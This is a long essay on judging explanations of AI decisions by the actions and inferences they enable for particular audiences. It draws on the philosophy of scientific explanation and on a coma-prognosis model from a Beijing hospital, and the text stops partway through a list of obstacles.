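# Judging explanations of AI decisions by the actions and inferences they enable

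## What the criterion says

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops ways to explain why an AI system produces its outputs. Many institutions ask for such explanations. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, cite a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, of which 73 proposed a transparency principle. There is much less agreement on what would meet the demand. A House of Lords committee wrote in 2018 that it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, which raises the question of who must find it satisfactory.

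Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient in a coma will not regain consciousness (a hospital in Beijing has used a model of this kind in its daily work). The doctor has a blood test that suggests the opposite, and needs to know how much weight to give the prediction. The patient's daughter may soon have to decide whether to agree to end life support. A manager at a second hospital is deciding whether to adopt the system for patients of different ages and with different illnesses. This one patient hardly matters to her decision, which depends largely on how well the system is likely to perform on new patients.

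An explanation that serves one of these people may be useless to the others. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, lists this among the objections to requiring explanations at all: an explanation that presupposes computer science may help manufacturers and auditors but gives a clinician almost nothing, and one simple enough for patients is of little use to the clinician either. The same observation can motivate the pragmatic criterion, which holds that an explanation is adequate to the extent that it enables its audience to take the actions or draw the inferences that are valuable in the context. The audience is whichever stakeholders the explanation is meant for, where a stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or oversees an AI system or is affected by its outputs.

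### Models and kinds of explanation

In this field, a model is a mathematical function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as measurements from a brain scan, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a prediction of recovery. A trained model learns the details of this function from examples instead of following rules that programmers write by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this works in neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Data pass through layers of simple connected units. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve its performance. Developers can read every weight, but the weights are only numbers, and researchers still have a poor understanding of how such models work internally.

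AI decisions are hard to explain partly because the models are complex. A large model may use thousands of variables, and raising one of them can increase the output in one case and decrease it in another, so there is no simple rule to report. Nyrup and Robinson also describe obstacles that would remain if the model were simple. A company may keep the relevant information secret, the audience may not know the technical vocabulary, and even a rule that everyone can read may not relate to anything the audience knows.

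Their example of this last problem is a system that predicts traffic jams at a road junction from camera footage, using the rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic engineer, because it has no "semantic mapping" onto the concepts she thinks with. If the pixels show the turn-off onto a main road that leads to the junction, she sees at once why the rule works and can work out that it may stop working when roadworks divert the traffic. If the pixels show a car park in another part of town, she knows what the system is tracking but not why it should matter. She then lacks domain knowledge, which she can't get by inspecting the model further.

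Most methods for explaining single outputs fall into a few families. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it as a list of numbers $e = [e_1, \dots, e_D]$, one for each of the $D$ input features. For a refused loan, the list might be "income −0.4, missed payments −0.3, years in current job +0.1". SHAP and LIME, two methods that appear very often in this literature, produce such scores. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as highlighted regions, such as a bright patch over the lower left lung in a chest X-ray.

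A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different, as in "with £3,000 more annual income, you would have got the loan". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of these methods, gives a standard way to search for one:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's actual input, $x'$ is an altered version of it, and $y'$ is the output she wanted. The first term is small when the altered input produces an output close to $y'$. The second, $d(x, x')$, measures the size of the alteration, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Choosing $d$ requires deciding how a change in income compares with a change of job, so even this formula contains an assumption about the person who will read the result.

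### Nyrup and Robinson's definition

Under the pragmatic criterion, it makes sense to ask which of these methods explains best only after someone has specified the audience and the purpose. Nyrup and Robinson build both into their definition of explainability. They treat explaining as an act of communication whose function is to give an audience some relevant understanding, an idea they take from earlier philosophy of science. They define a phenomenon $P$ as explainable by an explainer $S$ to an audience $A$, in a conversational context $C$, to the extent that $S$ can convey information to $A$ that enables $A$ to draw the inferences about $P$ that the purposes salient in $C$ require.

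The phenomenon can be a whole system, a model or a single prediction. The explainer can be a person, with or without an XAI tool, or a program that generates explanations by itself. The purpose, meaning what the audience should be able to achieve, has no letter of its own. It is part of the context, but it largely determines how explainable the phenomenon is. If the purpose changes, the same model, with the same documentation and the same doctor reading it, may go from explainable to barely explainable.

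The definition mentions only inferences, but it also covers actions because of what Nyrup and Robinson mean by understanding. Someone may have learned from a textbook that hard disks store programs and that overheating breaks components. Nyrup and Robinson would hesitate to say that she understands computers unless she can use those facts to reach conclusions. A theoretical inference ends in a belief about how things are, such as "The computer stopped because the hard disk broke." A practical inference ends in a view about what to do, such as "We should look for sources of overheating, so that this doesn't happen again." Information that enables practical inferences therefore puts people in a position to act.

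*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between "comprehension", knowing that something is so, and "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who study the insides of neural networks should judge their findings by how much they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the research field. A person can know what to do and still be unable to do it. The daughter may rightly conclude that she should get a second opinion, but no explanation of the model will help her get one if the hospital offers none.

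Nyrup and Robinson turn the definition into four questions for anyone who claims that a system is or isn't explainable. The first is to whom it needs to be explainable, and why. In the daughter's case, the purpose is to decide about life support. The second is what inferences she has to be able to draw to make that decision. She probably has to judge how likely the prediction is to be wrong, and whether anyone would learn more by waiting another month. The third is what information she needs for those inferences. It would help her to know how many patients with the same prediction later woke up and how long their doctors followed them, but not to see a list of brain regions with scores. The last is who should supply the information. Here the doctor looks like a better explainer than the software, since the daughter will have further questions.

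The order of the questions matters because a developer who starts from the third has a method that yields information and must then hope that somebody can use it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, complain that earlier work has not clearly connected the information in explanations with anything users do. Working through the questions in order can also lead a developer to conclude that simplifying the system or training the audience would be better than providing more information.

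In the 2022 definition, information passes from one party to the other. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) revised this in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, which describes explanation as an interaction and includes classroom teaching about AI among its cases. The revision fits the daughter better, because her second question will depend on the answer to her first.

### Where the definition is easy to misread

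What an explanation is and what makes one good are separate questions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts theories on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question with pragmatic theories, on which it is a good answer to give to a particular audience. A complete printout of a model's weights might be correct, but no patient would learn anything from it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) defines only what makes an explanation good. On its definition, an explanation is good if it changes the listener's beliefs in a way that helps him towards his goals, and it scores zero if it leaves his prospects unchanged.

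Nyrup and Robinson also draw this distinction. They give a test of whether a system is explainable to someone, but they do not claim that any information that passes the test is an explanation *of* the system. The hospital manager may mostly need to know how the developers tested the model and on which patients. A critic could fairly object that this explains nothing about how the model arrives at a prediction, but the manager would still have the information she needs.

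An explanation can also meet the criterion without leading to success. Nyrup and Robinson ask whether it would help "under the right circumstances", for instance with an audience that pays attention and makes an effort. In their example, Mo's fridge has broken down and he wishes that Jill, who understands it, were there. Whether Jill understands the fridge depends on whether she is able to repair it, even if she has no intention of doing so. Similarly, a doctor may ignore a good explanation, or use it well and still lose the patient, while a colleague with no explanation guesses right. A single outcome is therefore only weak evidence of an explanation's quality.

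This qualification could be abused, because if every failure is blamed on the circumstances, no trial can count against an explanation. The sensible reading is that the circumstances must resemble those in which people will use the explanation. One that works only for a clinician with twenty free minutes is not much use on a busy ward. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which names Nyrup and Robinson's paper as a precursor of a "pragmatic" turn in research on language models, raises the opposite worry, about successes. Researchers may find a pattern inside a model that predicts its behaviour accurately, and then find that altering the pattern does not reliably alter the behaviour. One use of a finding can succeed while another fails, and Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can help researchers specify when a success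 should carry over to new conditions.

What an audience wants can differ from what it should be able to do. Several accounts of explainability start from the audience's own goals, or from the goals that usually go with a role such as operating a system. Nyrup and Robinson start from the purposes of the people discussing whether the system is explainable, who may or may not include the audience. The daughter may want only reassurance, but if an ethics committee reviewing the system holds that relatives should be able to give or refuse informed consent, the committee's purpose sets the test in that discussion. A sales team might instead want clinicians to accept the output readily, and call the same system explainable. Each could be right by its own purpose. The framework shows that their disagreement is about values, but by design it does not settle it.

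Because of this neutrality, the criterion can count a false story as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson consider a coma patient whose relatives believe in astrology, in a context where the only purpose anyone has in mind is for the relatives to be able to tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. They accept that an astrological reading would then be a good explanation, but reply that such a context is rare, since people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and astrology doesn't help with that. They add that anyone who does aim only at a comforting story can be accused of paternalism or manipulation, which they think is a stronger criticism than objecting to the word "explanation".

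The reply is consistent, but it means that truth counts only when someone in the discussion includes it among the purposes. The 2018 paper on the goodness criteria had already noted that deceptive explanations might be useful, depending on the user's goals, and called this a thorny problem for every pragmatic theory. Much then depends on who takes part. If only the vendor and the hospital's finance department do, the definition itself will not protect the daughter.

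### Rival standards

The main technical alternative is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. A saliency map that highlights the lung is unfaithful if the model was responding to a label in the corner of the X-ray. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how much sense the explanation makes to the user. The unfaithful lung map could mislead a doctor because she would find it highly plausible.

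For many purposes, an explanation must be faithful to be useful. An auditor looking for a hidden flaw, for example, cannot use an appealing but false explanation. But faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness. Mansi and colleagues point to studies in which explanations did well on technical tests, yet non-technical users reported that they could do little with them. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, checks an explanation for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (its word for faithfulness) and usefulness, in that order. The pragmatic criterion instead starts with the explanation's use and requires as much faithfulness as that use needs.

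A second rival is the audience's satisfaction. *The What, the Why, and the How of Explanations in Automated Decision-Making* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) requires a system to satisfy the user's "subjective epistemic longing", that is, to help people learn what they want to know. The third treats an explanation as owed regardless of its use. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) presents explaining as a moral duty, and on such a view a rejected loan applicant could have a claim to the reasons even if she can do nothing with them.

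## Earlier theories of explanation and understanding

The pragmatic criterion judges an explanation by what a particular audience can do with it. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) started most of the modern debate about explanation with a theory that deliberately leaves the audience out. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and facts about the situation, and that whether the deduction gives anyone a feeling of understanding has no bearing on its quality. Their critics gradually brought the audience back, often in response to small examples that the theory got wrong.

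### Explanation as deduction

Suppose someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. When the heat gets through to the mercury, the mercury expands too, and by much more than glass does, so it climbs. This account contains facts about the situation (the tube is glass, there is mercury in it, the water is hot) and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The drop and the rise follow logically from these premises. For Hempel and Oppenheim, every explanation of an event has this form:

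$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

The $C$s are the facts about the situation, the $L$s are the laws, $E$ is the sentence describing the event, and $\vdash$ means that $E$ follows logically from the $C$s and $L$s.

According to Hempel and Oppenheim, a sound explanation has to meet four conditions. The event must follow from the premises, the premises must include laws that the deduction needs, the premises must be testable by observation in principle, and the premises must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered weakening the last condition to require only that the available evidence strongly support the premises. They rejected this because an account would then stop being a correct explanation when contrary evidence turned up, whereas people would normally say that it had never been correct.

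The same deduction would have been a prediction if someone had made it before the mercury moved. Hempel and Oppenheim thought explanations matter because of this predictive force, which lets people anticipate new events and to some extent control them. So they cared about usefulness in general, but did not ask whether a given person could use a given explanation.

Hempel and Oppenheim left understanding out of their theory of explanation because people confuse it with familiarity, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound explanation. The law of gravitation explains why objects fall, though it is less familiar than falling objects are. Vitalists explained living things by a "vital force", which sounds familiar but comes with no laws and no way to test it. Empathy is no better a guide, because if bombers attack a town for months, it is equally easy to "understand" that morale collapsed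 and that it hardened into defiance. Familiarity also varies from person to person, so Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that it can't be a standard for judging explanations.

This is a good argument against relying on a feeling. It does not apply if understanding is an ability, because an examiner can test for an ability. Several later philosophers treated understanding as an ability.

### Deductions that do not explain

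The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a well-known counterexample by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The premises are true, the generalisation arguably counts as a law, and the conclusion follows. Anyone who knew the premises would expect the conclusion, but the pills are not the reason he fails to get pregnant.

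Salmon first tried to express the missing relevance in probabilities. Among men, the pills make no difference:

$$P(\text{pregnant} \mid \text{male, pills}) = P(\text{pregnant} \mid \text{male}) = 0$$

Birth control pills change the probability of pregnancy among women, so they can help explain why a woman is not pregnant. Salmon once held that an explanation consists of the factors that change an event's probability. But probabilities alone cannot show what causes what, because different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities, and Salmon later gave up this approach. The same problem arises with AI systems. If a lending model has refused every applicant at one branch, applying at that branch perfectly predicts refusal, even if the model never receives the branch as an input.

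Another counterexample concerns the direction of explanation. Suppose a flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s$ when the sun is at angle $\theta$ above the horizon. Then $s = h / \tan\theta$, and the height seems to explain the length of the shadow. The same equation can be rearranged to give $h = s \tan\theta$, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height of the pole. Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions do not distinguish the two deductions.

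### Explanations as answers

The usual diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, takes a different view, which he introduces with a story. A guest at a French country house asks why the tower must cast such a long shadow over the terrace. His host says that he built it in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high, one foot for each year since her birth. Given the position of the sun, the height determines the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the host had killed a maid he loved and built the tower where he killed her. He made it tall enough that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In her version, the shadow seems to explain the height.

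Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that the host's wish for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. They are right about the cause, since the wish came before the tower and the shadow came after it. But the housemaid still tells the guest what the height was for, which he could not get from trigonometry.

Van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts, $Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$. The topic $P_k$ is the fact to explain. The contrast class $X$ contains the topic and the alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation $R$ is the kind of connection she wants to hear about. For example, someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know why this conductor is warped when another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. $R$ may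 be causal, or it may be functional if the shape serves a purpose in a power station. A good answer is true, raises the probability of the topic against its alternatives, and does this better than other available answers.

The contrast class is easy to overlook when software produces the explanation. An applicant who asks why a bank refused her may want to know why it refused her but accepted her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after accepting her last year. A feature attribution that compares her with the average applicant answers neither question.

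### Producing understanding and answering what-if questions

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein argued that someone explains why an event happened by saying something intended to make it understandable to an audience. The words alone are therefore not enough to identify an explanation, because the speaker's intention also matters. A mechanic who tells a driver "The brake fluid leaked out" so that he will understand why the brakes failed is explaining, but if she says the same words to get her apprentice to order more fluid, she is giving a hint.

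Nyrup and Robinson judge the act of explaining by its function of producing understanding, whatever the explainer intends. They acknowledge that people also use explanations to manipulate others into trusting them. They compare this with lying, which works only because people generally expect assertions to be true.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines more precisely what the audience should gain from a good explanation, namely the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) illustrates this with a man who has often heard on television that greenhouse gases warm the earth. He knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why, because he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption the size of Krakatoa's.

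Answers to such questions are useful to anyone who wants to change something, and Woodward ties explanation closely to manipulation and control. His account also handles the earlier counterexamples. If John Jones had stopped taking the pills, he would still not have become pregnant. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but using a second lamp to shorten the shadow doesn't change the pole's height. AI researchers generate counterfactual explanations, which answer Woodward's kind of question about a model's inputs, usually one at a time.

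Woodward's theory is practical, but it is not relative to an audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "pragmatic". In the first, a theory is pragmatic if it connects explanation with human goals such as prediction and control. Even Hempel's theory is pragmatic in this sense. In the second, a theory is pragmatic if the quality of an explanation depends on the context or on the beliefs and interests of particular people. The pragmatic criterion is pragmatic in both senses, but the first does not imply the second. For example, one could hold that a good explanation of a medical AI system supports control in general, without considering what the patient's daughter needs to decide.

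### Understanding as an ability

Explaining what makes information a useful explanation for somebody requires an account of what happens when she understands it. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, the reader of the computer textbook knows that overheating breaks components, but she doesn't know what to check when her own computer stops working. Adding another fact to the book, such as "a silent fan suggests overheating", might help, but she would still have to notice that the fan was silent and see that the fact applied. However many facts the book contains, she also needs to be able to use them.

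Several philosophers define understanding by such abilities. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) suggested that being able to think through counterfactual situations is a sign of understanding. Daniel Wilkenfeld (2013) described understanding a thing as having a mental representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. On these views, a person may understand something she cannot put into words. Páez mentions the orrery, a mechanical model of the planets. Someone who has played with one may grasp why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky without being able to state the explanation.

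De Regt also distinguishes understanding a theory, which means being able to use it, from understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it based on the theory. Boge applies this distinction to AI in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*. A scientist may understand the tool that explains a model, and through it something about the model, without understanding the proteins or particles the model makes predictions about. Boge therefore separates the immediate aim of explaining an AI system from the ultimate aim, which depends on where people use the system. In science, he takes that ultimate aim to be understanding the phenomenon.

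Boge thinks the ultimate aim in medical practice may be to use reliable methods with the patient's consent, or simply to save lives. He cites a conference whose attendees had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of killing them and a robot with a 2% risk. Nobody knew how the robot worked, and the attendees could ask no questions. All but one chose the human. An explanation that made patients accept the robot would serve Boge's ultimate aim, but reassurance alone could also make them accept it. To consent for good reasons, patients must be able to infer that the robot is safer.

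### How the two ideas combine

The subject of the verb "explain" can be a fact (a cold explains a sore throat), a theory (the germ theory explains infections) or a person (a doctor explains how a vaccine works). Many philosophers treat the fact or the theory as basic, but Angela Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation* (2016), and Wilkenfeld, in *Functional Explaining* (2014), start with the person. For Wilkenfeld, an explanation is whatever would, under the right circumstances, produce the right kind of understanding.

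Nyrup and Robinson derive the pragmatic criterion by combining this communicative view with an inferential view of understanding. If a good explanation gives its audience the relevant understanding, and that understanding is the ability to draw the inferences the purpose requires, then a good explanation enables its audience to draw those inferences.

Because the definition concerns only effects, an explanation no longer needs any particular structure. It need not contain a law, cite a cause, or let anyone deduce the event. This fits the variety of explanations that scientists accept. They can explain why cheetahs run at up to 120 km/h by their muscles and metabolism, by the fast prey they hunt, or by the sequence of species they descend from, and each may be the best explanation for somebody. The definition also gives the right result for the birth control pills. Someone who knows that John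 Jones is male can infer nothing more about pregnancy from the pills, and if she concludes that he should keep taking them, the information has done harm.

The flagpole is a harder case for Nyrup and Robinson's criterion. A surveyor who wants to know the pole's height can work it out from the shadow, so for her purpose the shadow passes the test, even though it does not explain the height. Nyrup and Robinson can accept this because they do not claim that everything that passes is an explanation *of* the thing in question. But their criterion cannot replace a theory like Woodward's, on which the height explains the shadow and not the reverse.

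### Must an explanation be true?

The criterion also drops Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that the premises be true. Páez argues that this is unavoidable for opaque AI systems. A traditional explanation gives true information about what produced the event. He says nobody can obtain this information for a deep neural network, because the function is too complicated, with perhaps millions of interdependent values, and because chance enters into the training. People can only have a simpler substitute model that approximates the original over some range of cases. The substitute is, strictly speaking, false, so if understanding required a true explanation, nobody could understand the system's decisions.

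Páez then points out that people understand much through falsehoods. An underground map is easier to use because it misstates the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels. An engineer can find out why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, which is false as a general theory. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives an opposing example, in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the real cause was faulty wiring. The man plainly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez thinks this case is persuasive only because it is so simple, and that the requirement that understanding rest on truth becomes doubtful wherever people have to rely on models and idealisations.

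His examples support a narrower claim. The map has to be right about the lines, the stations and where they meet. It correctly shows a passenger where to change trains, but it may mislead one who is deciding whether to walk instead. The error in the engineer's physics is too small to matter for a bridge, but he must be right about which part gave way. The homeowner's error affects what he needs to infer, so he will install cameras and leave the new wiring unchecked. The pragmatic criterion excludes only falsehoods that spoil the inferences a person needs to draw.

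This works only if people know where an approximation fails. Passengers know that the map is not to scale, but a doctor who sees a neat list of scores may not realise that it comes from a substitute model. Páez accepts this and requires substitute models to be as faithful as possible to the original, with their limits fully disclosed. He warns that oversimplified ones can mislead people and destroy their trust.

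Páez's claim that true explanations are impossible is less convincing. A trained lending model will normally give the same output for the same input, though chance in training may make it hard to say why it ended up with its particular weights. Anyone who can run the model can therefore check the statement that £3,000 more income would have changed the decision. Páez would answer that a few such checks are weak grounds for generalising, since only knowledge of how the model works shows what other changes would do. That limits what people can infer from a true statement, but it gives them no reason to accept a false one.

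### The objection that anything can explain anything

If an explanation needs no particular structure and does not always have to be true, it may seem that nothing excludes bad explanations. Kitcher and Salmon raised this objection to van Fraassen's theory, using the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. If the contrast class contains the other days of 1963 and the relevance relation $R$ is "astral influence", a true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as a relevant answer. It also counts as a good answer if astrological theory implies the date. They argued that, because van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on $R$, for any two true statements there is a context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

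Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this objection misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that a factor must be scientifically relevant before the context can select it. Someone who accepts current science should therefore reject the question about Kennedy's stars, so it doesn't matter how well an answer would score. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

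Kitcher and Salmon also argued that if van Fraassen restricts relevance enough to exclude astrology, he must admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond agreeing with what people observe, which his philosophy of science denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that scientists can identify objective relations only through the theories they accept, so he needs nothing beyond those theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this appeal to current science as plausible but unambitious. It makes an explanation little more than an answer that uses approved science, which doesn't help when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something rather than whether it is true.

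Nyrup and Robinson can't rely on the same defence, because they place no general restriction on purposes, and relatives at a patient's bedside may not be talking about science. They therefore concede that the stars could explain a coma to relatives who believe in astrology and want only a coherent story, though they think such contexts are rare.

Part of their reply does not depend on rarity. Once the audience and purpose are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether information improves the inferences the audience needs to draw. They compare "good explanation" with "tall". A person of 180 cm is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but this does not make height a matter of opinion. Similarly, information about the planets will not help the relatives judge whether the patient will wake, even if they firmly believe in astrology.

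Nyrup and Robinson also doubt that a truth condition would achieve much. An astrologer thinks that astrology is true, so critics would have to argue with him about the facts with or without such a condition. They also want to leave room for the view that helping some terminally ill patients tell a meaningful story about the end of their lives matters more than accuracy.

The reply defeats the charge of triviality, since most information is useless for any definite purpose. But Nyrup and Robinson concede more than they need to. They require the audience to draw inferences "competently", and a person can reason competently from false beliefs. If understanding is the ability to draw *correct* inferences, then relatives who conclude from the stars that the patient will wake in spring have understood nothing, and the astrological account fails. The underground map and Newtonian physics still qualify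 under this stricter reading, because people who use them sensibly reach correct conclusions. It excludes only accounts valued purely as stories. A comforting story may still be the right thing to offer a dying patient, but we need not call it a good explanation.

### Do people judge explanations by their use?

*Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports three online experiments that tested whether people rate explanations more highly when they suit the task. This is an empirical question, separate from the philosophical question of whether a good explanation *should* suit the task. Wilkenfeld is the philosopher whose account of explaining Nyrup and Robinson use.

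In the first experiment, 412 participants read about 16 invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface by day. Its light-seeking receptors make it rise, and it replenishes its oxygen at the surface. For each item, participants rated one explanation from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). A formal explanation cited the category ("because it's a glenta, and glentas rise"), a mechanistic one cited the receptors, and a teleological one cited the oxygen. A circular one was only the claim that some things rise to the surface.

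All participants had the same facts and differed only in their task. After each rating, some had to predict whether a new item shared the feature on the basis of its category, others on the basis of its causes or its functions. A further group had no second task. The mean ratings in the three task groups were:

| Explanation | Category task | Cause task | Function task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 4.03 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
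| Mechanistic | 7.46 | 7.44 | 6.64 |
| Teleological | 7.27 | 6.57 | 7.49 |
| Circular | 2.04 | 1.85 | 1.97 |

Formal, mechanistic and teleological explanations each got higher ratings from people with the matching task than from the other two groups on average. The effect of matching was small, with a partial eta squared (which runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.02, compared with 0.77 for the kind of explanation. In the mechanistic row, ratings were no higher with the cause task than with the category task. The difference comes entirely from people with the function task, who rated mechanistic explanations lower.

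Vasilyeva and colleagues then repeated the test with a different cover story, in which 496 participants played museum assistants. They had to group the exhibits, work out what produced their features, or work out what the features were for. Each question stated its contrast class, for example why a refrigerator lowers its temperature "as opposed to not lowering it", so the task could not work by changing how participants interpreted the question. Mechanistic explanations averaged 7.29 with the cause task and 6.19 with the function task, while teleological explanations averaged 6.90 with the cause task and 7.52 with the function task. The effect was not statistically significant for formal explanations. The researchers excluded 317 people who failed a memory check, nearly two in five of those who took part, so the results describe fairly attentive readers.

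The third experiment, with 246 participants, was meant to separate the effect of usefulness from that of attention. Some participants played a guessing game that taught them that either causes or functions were the better clue, with success rates of 90–95% against 55–60%. Those who learned that causes were more useful rated mechanistic explanations at 7.97, compared with 6.78 for those who learned that functions were. Teleological ratings hardly differed (5.95 and 6.13). Other participants played a shopping game that drew their attention to causes or functions without making either useful, and this had no significant effect on ratings. However, the direct comparison between the two games was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), and Vasilyeva and colleagues advise caution about it.

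They suggest that a person's task can provide the constraint on relevance that Kitcher and Salmon found missing. They also acknowledge that a traditional theorist could accept the results by saying that the task only determines which part of a complete explanation people want to hear.

These results don't show that the higher-rated explanations helped anyone. In the first experiment, participants made a prediction after every rating, but the researchers used these predictions only to keep the task in participants' minds and did not analyse them. In the third, they checked whether the games changed how people reasoned about new items and found no effect, possibly because most answers were already near the top of the scale. The participants were also rating explanations for their own use. Vasilyeva and colleagues leave open whether people can judge how useful an explanation will be to someone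 else, as a doctor must when she decides what to tell the patient's daughter.

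## Predicting recovery from coma and warning of sepsis

The prediction the patient's daughter has to weigh resembles the output of a real model, which Song, Yang and colleagues developed at a military hospital in Beijing and described in *Prognostication of chronic disorders of consciousness using brain functional networks* (2018). Their patients had survived a severe brain injury at least a month earlier but had not regained normal consciousness. Most were in a vegetative state, in which a person may be awake but shows no sign of awareness, and the others were minimally conscious. Press reports called them coma patients.

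### A linear model with nine inputs

Five of the model's inputs come from a functional MRI scan, which tracks activity across the brain while the patient lies at rest. Three of these measure how closely one brain area's pattern of connections resembles the pattern in healthy people, and two measure how far the activity in a pair of areas rises and falls together. The other four inputs record the patient's age, how long the condition has lasted, and whether the cause was trauma, a stroke or lack of oxygen (which takes two variables). The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

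$$\hat{s} = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{9} b_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is an input, rescaled so that years and brain measurements are comparable, and $b_i$ is its weight. The result $\hat{s}$ estimates the patient's score at least a year later on a responsiveness scale from 0 to 23. If $\hat{s}$ is 13.9 or more, the model predicts that the patient will recover consciousness, meaning that they will at least be able to follow commands. Older age and lack of oxygen lower the estimated score.

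Song and colleagues fitted the weights to 63 patients and tested the model on 49 others, some from the same hospital and some from one in Guangzhou. It was right about 88% of each group:

| | Beijing test group | Guangzhou test group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 | 24 |
| Patients who recovered consciousness | 12 | 6 |
| Correct predictions | 22 | 21 |
| Predictions of recovery that came true | 10 of 11 | 6 of 9 |
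| Predictions of no recovery that came true | 12 of 14 | 15 of 15 |
| Correct predictions without the brain scans | 17 | 20 |

In Guangzhou, predicting that nobody would recover would have been right for 18 of the 24 patients. Adding the scans to age, duration and cause produced only one more correct prediction there, but the scans helped much more in Beijing.

The daughter needs the error rate for predictions of no recovery, not the 88% figure. Across both groups, the model predicted that 29 patients would not recover, but two of them did. That error rate is low, but it comes from few patients, and such a mistake could be fatal. Nyrup and Robinson point out that a prediction of no recovery could lead a family to end life support, or a hospital to give treatment to somebody else. The model could also save lives. Eight of the Beijing test patients recovered after doctors had diagnosed them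 as vegetative, and the model had correctly predicted seven of these recoveries. According to a press report that Nyrup and Robinson cite, the doctors had scored these patients below the level at which families may legally withdraw life support.

Song and colleagues shared their code "for research only", although the Beijing hospital reportedly used the model in its daily work. Two later exploratory studies looked for other signs of recovery, but neither tested a tool that doctors were already using. *Investigating the mechanism and prognosis of patients with disorders of consciousness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined connections between the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and the rest of the brain. *Exploration of resting‐state brain functional connectivity as preclinical markers for arousal prediction* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study, measured brain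 activity with near-infrared light.

### Why its developers called it interpretable

Song and colleagues described their model as interpretable and hoped that this would reassure physicians and scientists about which predictors matter. They had good reason, because anyone who has the formula can see how each input changes the score. They also chose the five brain measurements from 253 candidates without transforming them, so each one still corresponds to a brain area or connection that neuroscientists study.

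The most important input, according to a statistical test, was a connection between the default mode network, which contributes to a person's inner thoughts, and the executive control network, which supports active exploration of the outside world. In healthy people, activity in one tends to fall as activity in the other rises. An earlier study had found this pattern only in healthy people and in patients who recovered consciousness, which fits the connection's weight in the model.

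Nyrup and Robinson assess the claim of interpretability with a list of five obstacles, any of which can stop people from drawing the inferences they need:

- **Secrecy:** the explainer will not, or may not, pass on the information.
- **Technical literacy:** the audience does not know the vocabulary.
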